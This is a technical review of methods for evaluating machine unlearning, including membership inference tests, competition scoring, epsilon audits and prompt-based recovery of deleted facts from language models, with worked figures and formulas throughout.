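Kurmanji and colleagues had already tried a per-example test on unlearning, but Hayes and colleagues showed how much the choice of test matters. They trained 256 ResNet-18 image classifiers, each on a random half of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images. They then unlearned 40 forget sets separately from each classifier, each set containing 200 images, all from the same class. This gave 10,240 unlearned models per method. They used half of these models to build the tests and the other half as targets. For every image, the test had 128 models that had unlearned it and 128 that had never seen it.

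Before any unlearning, the population test and the per-example test were both right more than 85% of the time. Two leading unlearning methods are SCRUB and ℓ1-sparse unlearning. SCRUB trains the model to depart from its original predictions on the forget set and keep them on the retain set. ℓ1-sparse unlearning fine-tunes the model on the retain set while pushing its weights towards zero. After either method, the population test's accuracy fell below 60%, which suggested good protection, but the per-example test's accuracy stayed above 70%, a margin over guessing two to three times as large.

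The language experiment is closer to Adler's case. Hayes and colleagues fine-tuned Google's PaLM 2 on 1,000 ordinary questions and answers plus 300 planted examples: 100 random strings, 100 private details such as a named person's salary, and 100 false answers. The model memorised all the planted examples. The researchers then tried to unlearn one group at a time, by gradient ascent or by fine-tuning on the rest. For the private details and the false answers, the per-example test's accuracy never fell below 80%.

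Unlearning could go too far on the random strings. With one method, the strings were hardest to detect after two passes through the data. Further passes made them far too improbable and therefore easier to detect, and by the tenth pass the attack did as well as it had before unlearning. Hayes and colleagues tried to prevent this by dropping each string from the procedure once its probability fell to the level given by a model never trained on it. Many dropped strings kept becoming less probable anyway, probably because the model was learning to give any random string a low probability, and the attack was still right more than 75% of the time.

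Unlearning also weakened privacy for data that nobody had asked to delete. With SCRUB and ℓ1-sparse unlearning, more than half of the retained images became easier to identify as training data. With NegGrad+, which combines gradient ascent on the forget set with ordinary training on the retain set, the share was nearly 70%. Hayes and colleagues suspect that the extra training on the retain set makes the model memorise it more closely. An adversary therefore has to decide whether each example was forgotten, retained or never seen, and the attack in *Revisiting Privacy Leakage in Machine Unlearning* trains a classifier to choose among the three.

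The test's result can vary by chance even for a single image. Hayes and colleagues took an image that the test usually identified as forgotten, with an average estimated probability above 90%, and repeated the procedure 100 times, changing only the order of the data. The test was wrong for ten of the resulting models. If a company runs its deletion once and the test fails on Adler's email, the failure may be due to chance.

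The test that needs less compute ranked the methods similarly to the one that needs more, which suggests that it might be good enough for choosing between them. However, *A Full-Pipeline Framework for Evaluating Membership Inference Attacks in Machine Learning* (2026) compares two newer methods, SalUn and SFR-on, and finds that the choice of attack can change which looks closer to retraining.

### Why averages mislead

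Suppose a company deletes the records of 100 people, and the deletion method leaves five of them fully exposed but protects the others perfectly. An adversary is always right about the five and can only guess about the other 95, so the expected accuracy is 0.05 × 100% + 0.95 × 50%, or 52.5%. That is close to the 50% expected from perfect deletion, even though the deletion has done nothing to hide the email if Adler is one of the five.

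The *true positive rate at a low false positive rate* shows the problem. The adversary answers "forgotten" only when the evidence is strong, so that it wrongly flags at most, say, 1% of unseen examples. Random guessing under that limit would catch 1% of the forgotten examples. In the example above, the adversary catches 6%: all of the exposed 5%, plus another 1% by guessing. With a limit of 0.1%, it still catches 5.1%, which is 51 times as many as random guessing would.

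A low false positive rate also matters because deletions are usually rare. If a fraction π of the records an adversary checks are deleted ones, the share of correct accusations is

precision = π · TPR / (π · TPR + (1 − π) · FPR)

With one deleted record for every 100 others, a test that catches 6% of deleted records at a false positive rate of 1% is right about fewer than 6% of the records it flags. Gulati and Wunder (2026), in *Deletion You Can Check*, found the same effect with much stronger detectors, which compare the model before and after deletion. These detectors ranked a deleted record above a retained one more than 99% of the time, but their projected precision at the same ratio was only between 37% and 79%.

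In *Gone but Not Forgotten*, Grimes, Abidi and colleagues argue for worst-case figures because people care about what happens to their own data, not the average. They also object to the amount of computation that per-example tests need, and estimate that one earlier version needs over 2.5 million unlearning runs for each method. Their version needs no new models for each new example and only one unlearning run. They describe it as weaker than the full test but much stronger than the usual simple classifier.

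### The NeurIPS competition

The first large unlearning contest used per-example tests to rank its entries. It ran in 2023 in connection with NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, and drew 1,121 teams. The teams received a model that estimates people's ages from photographs and had to remove the influence of some of the people in its training data, in at most about a fifth of the time retraining would take (Triantafillou, Kairouz and colleagues, 2024, *Are we making progress in unlearning?*).

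To score an entry, the organisers produced 512 unlearned and 512 retrained models and recorded each model's score on every forget-set photograph. For each photograph, they tried many simple rules for separating the two groups. Some rules used one threshold, and others used two and checked whether a score fell between them, because some methods produced scores that bunched in the middle of the retrained models' range. The organisers converted each rule's error rates into a value of ε and kept the largest, since unlearning has to withstand the strongest attack.

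A photograph then earned points according to its ε, and every additional 0.5 halved the points. One with an ε of 2.4 earned a sixteenth as much as one with 0.4. The average over all photographs was the *forgetting score*. The final score multiplied it by the unlearned model's accuracy relative to the retrained model's, on both the retain set and test data:

final score = forgetting score × (retain accuracy, unlearned / retrained) × (test accuracy, unlearned / retrained)

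An entry with 95% of the retrained model's accuracy on both sets would thus lose about a tenth of its forgetting score.

This scoring finds the worst attack on each photograph but then averages over the photographs, which brings back part of the problem with averages. A method that leaves every photograph with an ε between 0.5 and 1 gets half the maximum score, about the same as one that protects half the photographs almost perfectly and exposes the rest completely. Grimes and colleagues keep the full distribution of ε values for this reason.

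Several of the best entries beat five existing methods on both the forgetting score and the final score. Most first erased information, for example by resetting some layers or adding noise, and then repaired the damage by training on the retain set. The entry with the highest forgetting score removed 99% of the weights and also had the largest penalty for reduced accuracy. As the organisers acknowledge, the entrants had tuned their methods to this score, while the older methods had other goals. Only some of the winners kept their lead on a second dataset, which contained handwritten characters, when their methods were applied with little or no retuning.

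The organisers also compared the forgetting score with a much simpler measure, the gap in forget-set accuracy between the unlearned and retrained models. Methods with similar gaps had very different forgetting scores. An unlearned model can match the retrained model's accuracy on the deleted photographs while misclassifying different ones.

The evaluation still requires a lot of computation. In the most careful version, the organisers made up to 20 independent estimates, each using 1,024 original models and 1,024 retrained ones, for a total of up to 20,480 of each. Versions that reused models needed less computation and gave nearly the same ranking. The version that needed the least, which the competition itself had used, started every unlearning run from the same original model and underrated one of the top entries. If testing a deletion takes a company more computation than retraining,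 approximate unlearning loses its purpose. The organisers suggest spreading the computation over many deletions, but that works only if a method performs as well on new forget sets as on the ones tested.

### Choosing what to compare with

A membership test should do no better than chance on a model retrained without the deleted texts, but Gulati and Wunder found that a common form of the test does. They fine-tuned two small language models, Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen2.5-1.5B, on 1,000 texts and then repeated the fine-tuning without 200 of them. They measured the test's AUC, which is the probability that it ranks a random forgotten text above a random unseen one. Chance is 0.5, and an AUC far below 0.5 is as useful to an adversary as one far above it, because the adversary can reverse the test's answer.

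With scientific abstracts, the retrained models had AUCs of about 0.47, close to chance. With passages from books, their AUCs were 0.12 and 0.26. These models had never been fine-tuned on the 200 texts, so the low values were not caused by faulty deletion. The comparison passages came from a different group of books, and the test was detecting the difference between the groups. When Gulati and Wunder replaced the comparison passages with unused ones from the same group as the forget set, the Qwen model's AUC rose from 0.26 to 0.52.

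Tu, Hu and Ma (2024), in *Towards Reliable Empirical Machine Unlearning Evaluation*, offer a way to cancel such differences. Their *unlearning sample inference game* divides a dataset into a retain set, a forget set and a test set that is as large as the forget set. The adversary receives the unlearned model and examples from either the forget set or the test set, and has to say which set they come from. The advantage is an average over all possible divisions of the data:

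advantage = | average over divisions of [Pr("forget" | forget set) − Pr("forget" | test set)] |

Every example is in the forget set as often as in the test set. A retrained model depends only on the retain set, so swapping the forget and test sets does not change it. Any bias the adversary has about particular examples therefore cancels out across the swap, and its advantage against retraining is exactly zero.

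Testing every division is infeasible, so Tu and colleagues propose the *SWAP test*, which uses two. The tester picks one division at random, measures the difference, swaps the forget set and the test set, trains and unlearns again, and takes the absolute value of the average of the two results. Suppose an adversary calls every blurred photograph "forgotten", and 60% of the forget set is blurred but only 50% of the test set. This adversary appears to have an advantage of 0.1 against a retrained model. After the swap the figure is −0.1, so the average is zero. Tu and colleagues prove that if the two divisions were instead chosen independently at random, then under mild conditions some adversary could reach an advantage of 1 even against retraining, in effect by knowing which examples are in which set.

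They also prove that a certificate limits the advantage in their game, but this limit is twice the earlier one for telling unlearned from retrained models. The doubling makes sense because the game compares two unlearned models, one with the first set removed and one with the second, and each may differ from retraining in its own direction. For δ = 0, the limit reaches 1 at an ε of about 1.1, so it does not constrain the advantage at larger ε. In the experiments, scores worsen as ε grows, but the models were trained with differential privacy at ε = 50 and above, so the results do not test the limit.

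The scores also depend heavily on the attacker. Tu and colleagues report one minus the best attack's advantage, so that perfect unlearning scores 1. On CIFAR-10, without differential privacy, retraining scored 0.993 and the best approximate method, selective synaptic dampening, scored 0.888. A model that had unlearned nothing still scored 0.587, so even in this easiest case the best attack's advantage was only 0.41. None of the attacks used a separate test for each example. The SWAP test ensures that retraining gets a perfect score, but with weak attackers other methods get good scores too.

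### Separating two questions

Naderloui, Yan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Rectifying Privacy and Efficacy Measurements in Machine Unlearning* that U-LiRA mixes up two questions. An outsider who attacks a company's model after a deletion always faces an unlearned model, and wants to know whether Adler's email was among the deleted data. U-LiRA compares that model with retrained ones, which have not been through unlearning, so part of the difference may come from the unlearning procedure rather than from Adler's email.

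Their framework, RULI, adds a third group of models. These never saw the email but did unlearn other data. RULI then computes two ratios for the score o:

privacy leakage = p(o | unlearned the email) / p(o | unlearned other data, never saw the email)

efficacy = p(o | unlearned the email) / p(o | retrained without the email)

The second ratio corresponds to distinguishability as defined at the start. RULI also replaces the normal curve with a smooth curve fitted directly to the scores, which helps when unlearning has distorted their distribution.

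The other correction is to test the examples that a model memorises most. Most studies delete random examples, but models memorise only some of their data strongly, so a random forget set consists mostly of easy cases. Naderloui and colleagues used an ordinary membership attack to find the most memorised images. They then deleted these vulnerable images together with well-protected ones, and attacked only the vulnerable ones. The table gives the privacy test's true positive rates on CIFAR-10 at a false positive rate of 1%.

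| Unlearning method | Random images | Vulnerable images, deleted together with protected ones |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ1-sparse | 1% | 1.9% |
| SCRUB | 3% | 8.5% |
| NegGrad+ | 4% | 18.5% |
| Gradient ascent, then fine-tuning | 7% | 22.8% |

Each figure comes from one run with a few hundred images per group, where 1% is a handful of images. Small differences therefore mean little, but the increase for the last three methods is large. Naderloui and colleagues suspect that these methods average their updates over a batch of examples, and that the average is too weak for the examples the model memorised best. In a language experiment, they made fine-tuned models unlearn memorised seven-token sequences from Wikipedia text, and the test identified up to 54% of these sequences at the same false positive rate.

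The privacy and efficacy tests can give very different results. On average over ten runs, the privacy test caught only 1.4% of the vulnerable images that ℓ1-sparse unlearning had deleted, barely more than guessing would. The efficacy test caught 23.3% and had an accuracy of 81%. An outsider would learn almost nothing about whether a given image had been deleted, even though the model clearly differed from a retrained one. The rates were closer for SCRUB, at 11.8% on the privacy test and 8.8% on the efficacy test.

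Most of RULI's gain in detecting leakage comes from the choice of examples, not from the new ratio. When Naderloui and colleagues ran their own version of U-LiRA against SCRUB, it detected 1.1% of images from a single class and 8.6% of vulnerable images. Using RULI instead on the single-class images raised the rate only to 1.7%.

The RULI study's version of U-LiRA was also much less accurate than the original, reaching 54% against SCRUB where Hayes and colleagues had reported over 70%. The two studies trained their models differently. Hayes and colleagues' classifiers averaged 73% accuracy on new images, while those in the RULI study reached at least 88%. A model that does poorly on new images has often memorised its training images, which makes them easier to detect. This may explain the difference, though neither study tested it. An attack's accuracy against an unlearning method therefore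 means little without a description of the model the method was applied to.

RULI needs less computation than U-LiRA because it uses one set of models for several tests. For 1,200 target images, Naderloui and colleagues estimate that RULI takes 36 times the computation of a single shadow model, while U-LiRA takes about 270 times.

### Estimating the forgotten share without extra models

Sun, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *SMI*, want to avoid shadow models. They object that membership attacks are trained to separate training data from unseen data, but auditors apply them to forgotten data, which may resemble neither. If an attack doesn't classify a forgotten example as training data, the auditor counts the unlearning as successful, although the attack may have failed only because it wasn't trained on forgotten data. This criticism applies to population attacks that use retained and unseen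 examples, but less to U-LiRA and RULI, which learn from models that have unlearned the example.

Their method, statistical membership inference, looks at the features that the model computes internally for each example. It treats the features of the forget set as a mixture of those of retained data and those of unseen data:

forget set ≈ (1 − ρ) · retained data + ρ · unseen data

The share ρ that fits best is the estimated degree of forgetting. For example, if a feature averages 10 on retained data, 4 on unseen data and 5 on the forget set, ρ is 5/6, or 83%. The full method matches the spread of many features at once, and a second version, SMI-M, compares the distributions more flexibly. Repeating the estimate on random resamples of the forget set gives a range of values that indicates how stable the estimate is.

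Sun and colleagues first applied SMI-M to retrained models, for which the correct result is that 100% of the deleted images are unseen. SMI-M estimated between 90% and 94%, while RULI classified between 73% and 90% as unseen. SMI-M therefore still wrongly counts 6% to 10% of the deleted images as part of the training data. Its estimates are more useful for comparing unlearning methods. For a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, the estimate was 90% for retraining, 76% for SCRUB, 63% for fine-tuning and 33% for Fisher forgetting. An audit took about four seconds, while training a single shadow model took 41 minutes.

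The researchers' own objection that forgotten data can resemble neither retained nor unseen data applies to the mixture too, because no value of ρ describes such data correctly. An image that unlearning has pushed beyond the unseen ones would get a ρ near 100%, the highest value the method allows, even though an adversary could easily recognise it. The estimate also needs about 200 examples to settle, so it can describe a batch of deletions but can't show whether Adler's email was one of the failures.

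### What a membership test leaves open

A membership test may detect nothing because it is too weak, so Sarmasarkar and colleagues use such tests only to derive lower bounds on ε.

A score near chance can also come from general damage to the model, and even methods that remove nothing can pass some membership tests. When Gulati and Wunder varied the strength of gradient ascent on the Llama model, four of seven settings brought the average AUC close to 0.5, but all four ruined the model. Perplexity on retained text, which measures how badly the model predicts each token, rose by a factor of 13 to nearly 50 million. Gulati and Wunder therefore also require that the loss on the forget set move at least half as far as it does under retraining, while predictions on other text stay nearly unchanged. On the abstracts, retraining met all the conditions in every run, but no tested setting of three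 approximate methods did.

The tests also reveal little about the content of a deleted fact. To run U-LiRA on Adler's email, the adversary must already have the email, including the number 2893. A successful test confirms only that the email was once in the training data, although this may be harmful in itself if, for example, the data came from a clinic's patients.

An adversary who has the email without the number could run the test on all 10,000 possible codes, scoring only the four digits. At a false positive rate of 1%, about 100 wrong codes would pass. If the test identified the true code 20% of the time, roughly as often as RULI identified the vulnerable images after gradient ascent, the adversary would have a list of about 100 codes with a 20% chance of including Adler's. A hundred blind guesses would have a 1% chance of including it. A membership test that would seem fairly weak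 to an auditor could therefore make recovery within about 100 guesses twenty times as likely, though the adversary would still fail 80% of the time.

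## Measured lower bounds on distinguishability

The error rates of a membership test give a lower bound on ε. An *audit* also allows for sampling error, so its result is a statement such as "with 95% confidence, ε is at least 2". A bound above the ε that a certificate claims can refute the claim, but a bound below it can't confirm the claim, because another adversary might guess better.

The confidence level matters because an auditor can guess correctly by luck. In one standard audit, adapted from differential privacy, the auditor tries to tell apart two models that unlearned different data, and makes one guess per run. Sarmasarkar and colleagues note that this audit's lower bound is still zero after ten runs, even if every guess is correct. Their own audit, published in July 2026, gets more evidence from each run because the auditor makes many guesses about the same model.

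### Guessing which half the model unlearned

The audit works as follows:

1. Set aside some candidate examples and split them into m batches. The remaining data are the retain set.
2. Choose half of the batches at random, train a model on them together with the retain set, and then unlearn them. The other half never enters training.
3. Show the auditor the unlearned model. The auditor names r/2 batches as unlearned and r/2 as never seen, and abstains on the rest.
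4. Count the correct guesses. Random guessing gets r/2 right on average.
5. Repeat with new random halves and average the counts.

The auditor first runs the same procedure on known halves to learn how the resulting models score each example, much as in the likelihood-ratio tests above. The auditor also knows the initial weights and the order of the data, which stay fixed in every run. Fixing them makes traces of the deleted data easier to see, because the models differ only due to the forget set and any remaining randomness, such as added noise.

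For a method that adds no noise, fixing these things leaves almost no randomness. Different forget sets then produce different weights nearly every time, so the true ε is very large or infinite. A finite bound for such a method reflects how much of the difference the auditor could detect in the model's outputs.

### From correct guesses to ε

With six batches, there are 20 ways to choose three. If the unlearned model is indistinguishable from a retrained one, it holds no information about the choice, and the auditor names the right three with probability 1/20. If the method satisfies some ε with δ = 0, the limit is

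Pr(right half) ≤ e^(2ε) / (e^(2ε) + M − 1)

where M is the number of possible halves, here 20.

The auditor compares unlearned models with one another, as in the game of Tu and colleagues. Each may differ from the same retrained model by a factor of e^ε, so the exponent for two unlearned models is 2ε. Sarmasarkar and colleagues therefore derive a bound on 2ε and halve it to get a bound on ε.

At ε = 1, the limit is 28% per run, so an auditor would have at most a 3 in a million chance of naming the right half in all ten runs. That bound rises to 5% at ε = 2.0, so an auditor who is right all ten times can reject every smaller value of ε with 95% confidence.

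For partly correct answers, Sarmasarkar and colleagues count how many of the possible halves agree with the auditor's guess in exactly u places. Multiplying this count by the limit above bounds the probability of u correct guesses, and a standard tail inequality extends the result to an average over runs. The auditor fits normal curves to the scores, but the lower bound on distinguishability holds even if the scores aren't normal. A poor fit makes the auditor's guesses less accurate, which lowers the bound.

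### Batch size and abstentions

Even a perfect auditor can't exceed a ceiling set by the number of batches and runs. Sarmasarkar and colleagues give ceilings of 4.00 for six batches and 67.87 for 100, with ten runs. These match their formula before halving, so in terms of ε they are about 2 and 34. Smaller batches raise the ceiling because there are more possible halves, but each batch leaves a weaker trace. The choice had a large effect when they audited gradient ascent on CIFAR-100:

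| Images per batch | Number of batches | Highest bound on ε |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4,500 | 90.1 |
| 10 | 450 | 65.2 |
| 100 | 45 | 13.3 |
| 500 | 9 | 1.3 |

The bound of 13.3 is the highest that 45 batches can give, so that auditor made no mistakes in any run. With single images, the auditor made many mistakes, but the bound was almost seven times as high.

Letting the auditor abstain raises the bound up to a point. With single images, the bound was 17.5 for 100 guesses, 90.1 for 2,000 and 66.6 for 4,000. Under the formula, these bounds imply that the auditor was right about 89%, 71% and 63% of the time. A few confident guesses provide too little evidence for a high bound, but forcing the auditor to guess when it is unsure lowers its accuracy.

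For their main results, Sarmasarkar and colleagues audited methods without guarantees using single images and 3,000 guesses. For certified methods, they used six batches of 750 images, and the auditor compared all 20 possible sets of three batches.

### Results on images and text

The image classifier was about 55% accurate on new CIFAR-100 images. Its 4,500 candidates were either sampled at random or came from largely different classes than the retain set. The text model predicted Shakespeare's plays one character at a time. Its candidates were the lines of 33 of the 300 speaking roles, cut into 400 pieces. The auditor made 100 guesses per run.

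| Method | CIFAR-100, random split | CIFAR-100, split by class | Shakespeare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hessian-based update | 142.5 | 10 | 4.18 |
| Alternating ascent and descent | 96 to 101 | 0 to 66 | 0.17 to 14.42 |
| Fine-tuning on the retain set | 81.5 | 84 | 16.06 |
| Ascent on the forget set | about 80 | 86 | 0.17 |
| Model clipping (certified) | 0 | 0 | not tested |

Model clipping, a version of Koloskova and colleagues' method, limits the length of the weight vector at every noisy step. Its measured lower bound was zero at nominal values of ε from 1 to 100,000. Rewind-to-delete, the other certified method, had somewhat higher but still small bounds.

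The lower bound of 142.5 on ε corresponds to an auditor who was right on only about 71% of 3,000 guesses. The bound is so large (e^142.5 has 62 digits) because ε here describes the deletion of 2,250 images at once, and weak evidence about each image adds up. For a single record such as Adler's email, being right 71% of the time is an advantage of about 0.43. The bound also does not show how often an attacker would recover Adler's number, because limiting recovery requires an upper bound on ε.

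On Shakespeare, the auditor could detect almost nothing after ascent on the forget set, where the bound was 0.17, or about 56 correct guesses out of 100. Overshooting probably doesn't explain the low bound, since the auditor had learned how such models score the deleted text and could have used an unusually high loss as evidence. The strength of the ascent may matter more. Its step size was 50 times as large as on CIFAR-100, and the alternating method's bound also fell from 13.15 to 0.17 when the researchers gave ascent more weight and continued it for longer. Accuracy on new text stayed near 53% in nearly every setting.

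### The Hessian-based method

The highest bound was measured for a method that comes with a proof. Like Guo and colleagues' method for linear models, it estimates the retrained weights in one step from the gradient and the curvature of the loss (the *Hessian*), then adds noise. Sarmasarkar and colleagues write that the proof requires a convex loss, which the network does not have. They call the result the clearest demonstration of their auditor's value.

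The proof doesn't require convexity. *Towards Certified Unlearning for Deep Neural Networks* (Zhang, Dong and colleagues, 2024) avoids that assumption by adding a damping term λ to the curvature, which makes the loss behave like a single valley near the current weights. *A Robust Certified Machine Unlearning Method Under Distribution Shift* (2026) describes the method the same way. The theorem requires a limit on the length of the weights and a λ larger than the norm of the Hessian, which is roughly the steepest curvature in any direction. Zhang and colleagues measured a norm of about 12 for a small network and set λ to 200 and 2,000 for two larger ones. The corresponding term in the audit was 0.0005, so the audited version almost certainly fell outside the theorem because its damping was too weak, not because the loss was non-convex.

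The result also doesn't contradict the guarantee Zhang and colleagues claimed for their own experiments, with ε between 100 and 5,000 and δ between 0.1 and 1. That guarantee is very weak, since even a δ of 0.1 allows it to fail completely in a tenth of cases.

The audit does show that the deletion worked badly as performed. The unlearned model still classified 67% of the forgotten images correctly, compared with 69% of the retained images and 51% of new ones. Five times as much noise reduced the bound to 28.5 and accuracy on new images to 42%. Ten times as much reduced them to 0.20 and 19%.

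### What a bound near zero can mean

A weak audit partly explains the result for model clipping. With six batches and 100 runs, the highest bound the formula can give is about 3.2, so no auditor could have refuted a claim of ε = 10, let alone 100,000. For the methods without guarantees, the ceiling was around 1,000. This difference in set-up accounts for some of the "sharp separation" that Sarmasarkar and colleagues describe between certified and heuristic methods. Their bound for gradient ascent was about 80, but it was no more than 1.3 when they used nine batches.

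They chose large batches because noise hides small ones especially well. When they weakened model clipping so that its certificate no longer applied, and had the auditor score each batch separately, the bound after the first step was 0.112 with batches of 750 and only 0.007 with batches of 100. But their auditor saw only the model's outputs, while the certificate also covers an adversary who reads the weights.

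Real forgetting is also part of the explanation, though the model forgets much else too. In the run with a nominal ε of 100,000, each noisy step shrank the weights to a total length of at most 0.225 and added noise of 0.001 to each weight. The network has roughly 270,000 weights, so the noise had a total length of about 0.5, more than twice that of the weights. In a similar experiment by Koloskova and colleagues, 30 noisy steps reduced accuracy almost to zero. Fine-tuning then overtook retraining within about one pass through the data, which suggests some useful information had survived. *Sequential Subspace Noise Injection Prevents Accuracy Collapse in Certified Unlearning* reports that later fine-tuning often does not fully restore the lost accuracy.

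Rewind-to-delete passed the audit, but with a classifier that had learned little to begin with. Trained with the full-dataset steps that the method's proof requires, the classifier reached only about 4% accuracy on 100 classes. The result is therefore weak evidence of how the method would perform on a useful model.

The remaining explanation is that the proof is loose. If the unlearned and retrained weights are much closer together than the proof's upper bound, the model is safer than its nominal ε implies. In one experiment by Zhang and colleagues, the upper bound was 35,078 without damping, while the measured distance was 26.5. With the strongest damping, the bound was 43.8 and the measured distance was 26.2.

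Sarmasarkar and colleagues used convex problems to distinguish a loose proof from a weak audit. These problems have so few weights that the auditor can fit a distribution to them directly. The auditor also compares deletion with the same procedure run on an empty forget set, which removes the factor of two.

For a linear regression protected only by added noise, nominal values of 1, 5 and 20 gave measured lower bounds of 0.39, 1.45 and 4.43. For a Newton-type method on a cubic loss with a single weight, nominal values of 5, 100 and 400 gave 0.29, 2.33 and 6.24. Both series level off near 10.2, the largest bound this auditor could produce with 200,000 test draws.

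The gaps are far smaller than for neural networks, and much of what remains arises because the unlearned and retrained weights are closer together than the proof allows for. In the cubic problem, the distance between them was at most 22% of the proof's limit, even though the researchers had searched for settings that would maximise this percentage. For logistic regression it was 0.003%, and the measured bound was zero. A method can therefore have a measured bound of zero simply because its proof requires far more noise than the particular problem needs.

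### Testing δ = 0

The main audit tests claims with δ = 0, while the certificates it examines allow a positive δ, such as the 10⁻⁵ that Koloskova and colleagues used. No amount of Gaussian noise gives a finite ε at δ = 0, because the ratio between a normal curve and a shifted copy of it grows without limit in the tails. A high bound at δ = 0 therefore would not by itself refute a certificate with δ = 10⁻⁵. The zero bounds for model clipping are unaffected, since allowing a positive δ only makes a claim harder to reject.

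Sarmasarkar and colleagues derive a version for positive δ, but it adds a term proportional to K · δ, where K is the number of different answers the auditor could give. With 4,500 single images, K has roughly 2,000 digits, so even δ = 10⁻¹⁰ makes the test useless.

With six batches, K is only 20 and the term hardly matters. The obstacle is then the comparison through the retrained model, which increases δ to (1 + e^ε)δ. For δ = 10⁻⁵, that is about 0.00004 at ε = 1 but 0.22 at ε = 10. An audit with six batches could therefore test a strict certificate at its stated δ, but not a loose one.

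### Retained data in differentially private models

A company may have promised everyone in its training data a certain level of differential privacy before Adler asks for a deletion. Gu, He and Chen (2025), in *Auditing Approximate Machine Unlearning for Differentially Private Models*, checked whether that promise still holds for the people whose data remains. They estimated the true and false positive rates of a membership attack separately for each image. After unlearning, the risk to a deleted image should be lower than before, and the risk to a retained image should still be within the promised ε.

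Researchers trained 500 image classifiers on random halves of the data and applied three approximate unlearning methods, including selective synaptic dampening and SalUn. In ordinary models, a small share of the deleted images became easier to detect. In differentially private models, all the deleted images became safer, but some retained images exceeded the limit. This happened more often when the researchers deleted the images most at risk, and less often when the guaranteed ε was larger.

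Gu and colleagues connect this to the "privacy onion effect", in which removing the most exposed records leaves others exposed in their place. The differential privacy guarantee continues to hold if the company processes the finished model without looking at the data again, but a deletion method that goes back to the retained data without adding suitable noise loses it.

The measurements are weaker evidence than the failure rates suggest. Gu and colleagues sometimes compare ε with the ratio of true to false positives and sometimes with its logarithm. At ε = 2, the correct test, which uses the logarithm, allows a ratio of up to about 7.4, while the other allows only 2, so an image with a ratio of 3 would pass the correct test but fail the other. For each image, they also pick the threshold that gives the highest ratio, using about 250 models trained with the image and 250 without it, and they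 report no confidence limits. Among tens of thousands of images, some would probably exceed the ε limit by chance.

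## Recovery experiments that use only queries

In the simplest recovery experiments, the attacker can only send prompts and collect candidate answers from the replies. The results depend heavily on how many candidates it may collect and how the experimenter decides whether a reply contains the deleted fact.

### Recovery within B candidates

Patil, Hase and Bansal (2023), in *Can Sensitive Information Be Deleted From LLMs?*, count a fact as recovered if the correct answer is among B candidates that the attack produces. For N deleted facts, where yᵢ is the answer to question i and Cᵢ is the set of candidates for it,

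AttackSuccess@B = (number of questions i for which yᵢ is in Cᵢ) / N

They give three reasons for allowing more than one guess. An attacker may be able to check each candidate, as when a login allows several password attempts. An attacker may also act on all the candidates at once, for example by harassing someone at several possible email addresses. Finally, people who already know the answer, such as the data's owner or a regulator, may demand that nobody can get it onto a short list. If a model reliably put Adler's number among ten candidates, Adler would be unlikely to accept that the company had deleted it.

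Patil and colleagues chose 587 facts that GPT-J, an open language model, could already state, and deleted them one at a time. Their main deletion method, ROME, changes one weight matrix so that the model gives a new answer to a given prompt, in this case "dummy". The edits succeeded almost perfectly by the usual measure, which is based on the model's response to that exact prompt. The query-only attack had a second model rephrase the prompt and then sampled the edited model's answers to each version. It recovered 29% of the facts with B = 20.

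An attacker with the model's weights recovered 38% of the facts at the same budget. Multiplying the vector that one layer passes to the next by the model's output matrix gives a probability for every possible next token. The deleted answer often ranked high in the middle layers and disappeared only at the end. A single guess recovered 18% of the facts, and none of the attacks recovered many more facts with more than 20 candidates.

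Patil and colleagues then extended the deletion to the intermediate layers, which cut the success rate of attacks on the hidden vectors to 2.4% or less. Rephrasing the prompt still recovered 28% of the deleted facts. Including rephrased prompts in the deletion helped only if the attacker used exactly the same ones.

Some of the rephrasing attack's 29% success rate probably comes from guessing. In the study's example, the deleted answer is "Spain", and a list of twenty countries would often include Spain regardless of what the model had stored. The attack also recovered between 20% and 29% of the facts under all six versions of the ROME edit, as one would expect if many of its successes didn't depend on the edit. Measuring how much of the 29% is guessing would require a model that never learned these facts.

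### Asking the same question many times

A deployed language model usually picks each token at random according to its probabilities, so the same question can get a different answer each time. Most unlearning benchmarks instead use *greedy decoding*, which always takes the most probable token. Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2025), in *Leak@k*, draw k answers, score each from 0 to 1 for how much of the deleted fact it reveals, and keep the highest score. Their metric is the expected value of that maximum:

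leak@k = E[max(S₁, …, S_k)]

If the score is yes or no, and each answer reveals the fact with probability p, this equals 1 − (1 − p)^k. A 1% chance per answer grows to 1 − 0.99^128, or about 72%, over 128 answers.

In practice p is unknown. The tester draws n answers, where n is at least k, and finds that c of them reveal the fact. Now pick k of the n answers at random. There are C(n, k) ways to do this, and C(n − c, k) of them include none of the revealing answers. The estimate is therefore

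1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

With n = 4, c = 1 and k = 2, three of the six possible pairs of answers exclude the revealing one, so the estimate is 1 − 3/6 = 0.5. The estimator is unbiased because k answers picked at random from n independent ones are distributed like k fresh answers, which all fail to reveal the fact with probability (1 − p)^k. The more obvious method, estimating p as 1/4 and computing 1 − 0.75² ≈ 0.44, gives results that are too low on average. For graded scores, Reisizadeh and colleagues apply the same formula at every possible threshold and average the results.

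An unbiased estimate can still be far off for a single question. Suppose none of 200 answers contains Adler's number. The probability per answer could still be as high as 1.5% (at 95% confidence). At that rate, there is an 86% chance that at least one of 128 new answers would contain the number. The metric works better as an average over many questions.

Reisizadeh and colleagues used TOFU, a benchmark of questions about 200 invented authors. They fine-tuned a small Llama model on all the authors, used various methods to make it unlearn 20 of them, and drew 200 answers to each of the 400 questions about those 20. A classifier marked an answer as revealing if it implied the reference answer. Generating the 80,000 answers took about ten minutes and scoring them took half an hour, so an attacker could easily do the same with a model of this size.

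Negative preference optimisation (NPO), one of the tested methods, lowers the probability of the forget-set answers relative to the original model. Its leakage was 0.206 for one answer and 0.745 for 128. If every question had the same 20.6% chance per answer, twenty answers would reveal 99% of the facts. The slower rise means the risk varies widely between facts, with some appearing in most answers and others in almost none.

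For NPO, greedy decoding gave an average leak rate similar to that of sampling, with 19% of the questions leaking, but some questions that seemed safe under greedy decoding leaked under sampling. Among the 81% that did not leak under greedy decoding, about one sampled answer in nine revealed the fact. Among the 19% that did, only 62% of sampled answers revealed it. These two differences nearly cancelled out in the average.

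An unlearned model may complete a whole answer once it has produced the correct first token, even if that token was unlikely. In an experiment on news articles, an unlearned model was supposed to forget that a driving test costs £45.50. It gave the correct first digit after the pound sign a probability of only 18%, but it gave the correct last digit a probability of 86% once the earlier digits were in place.

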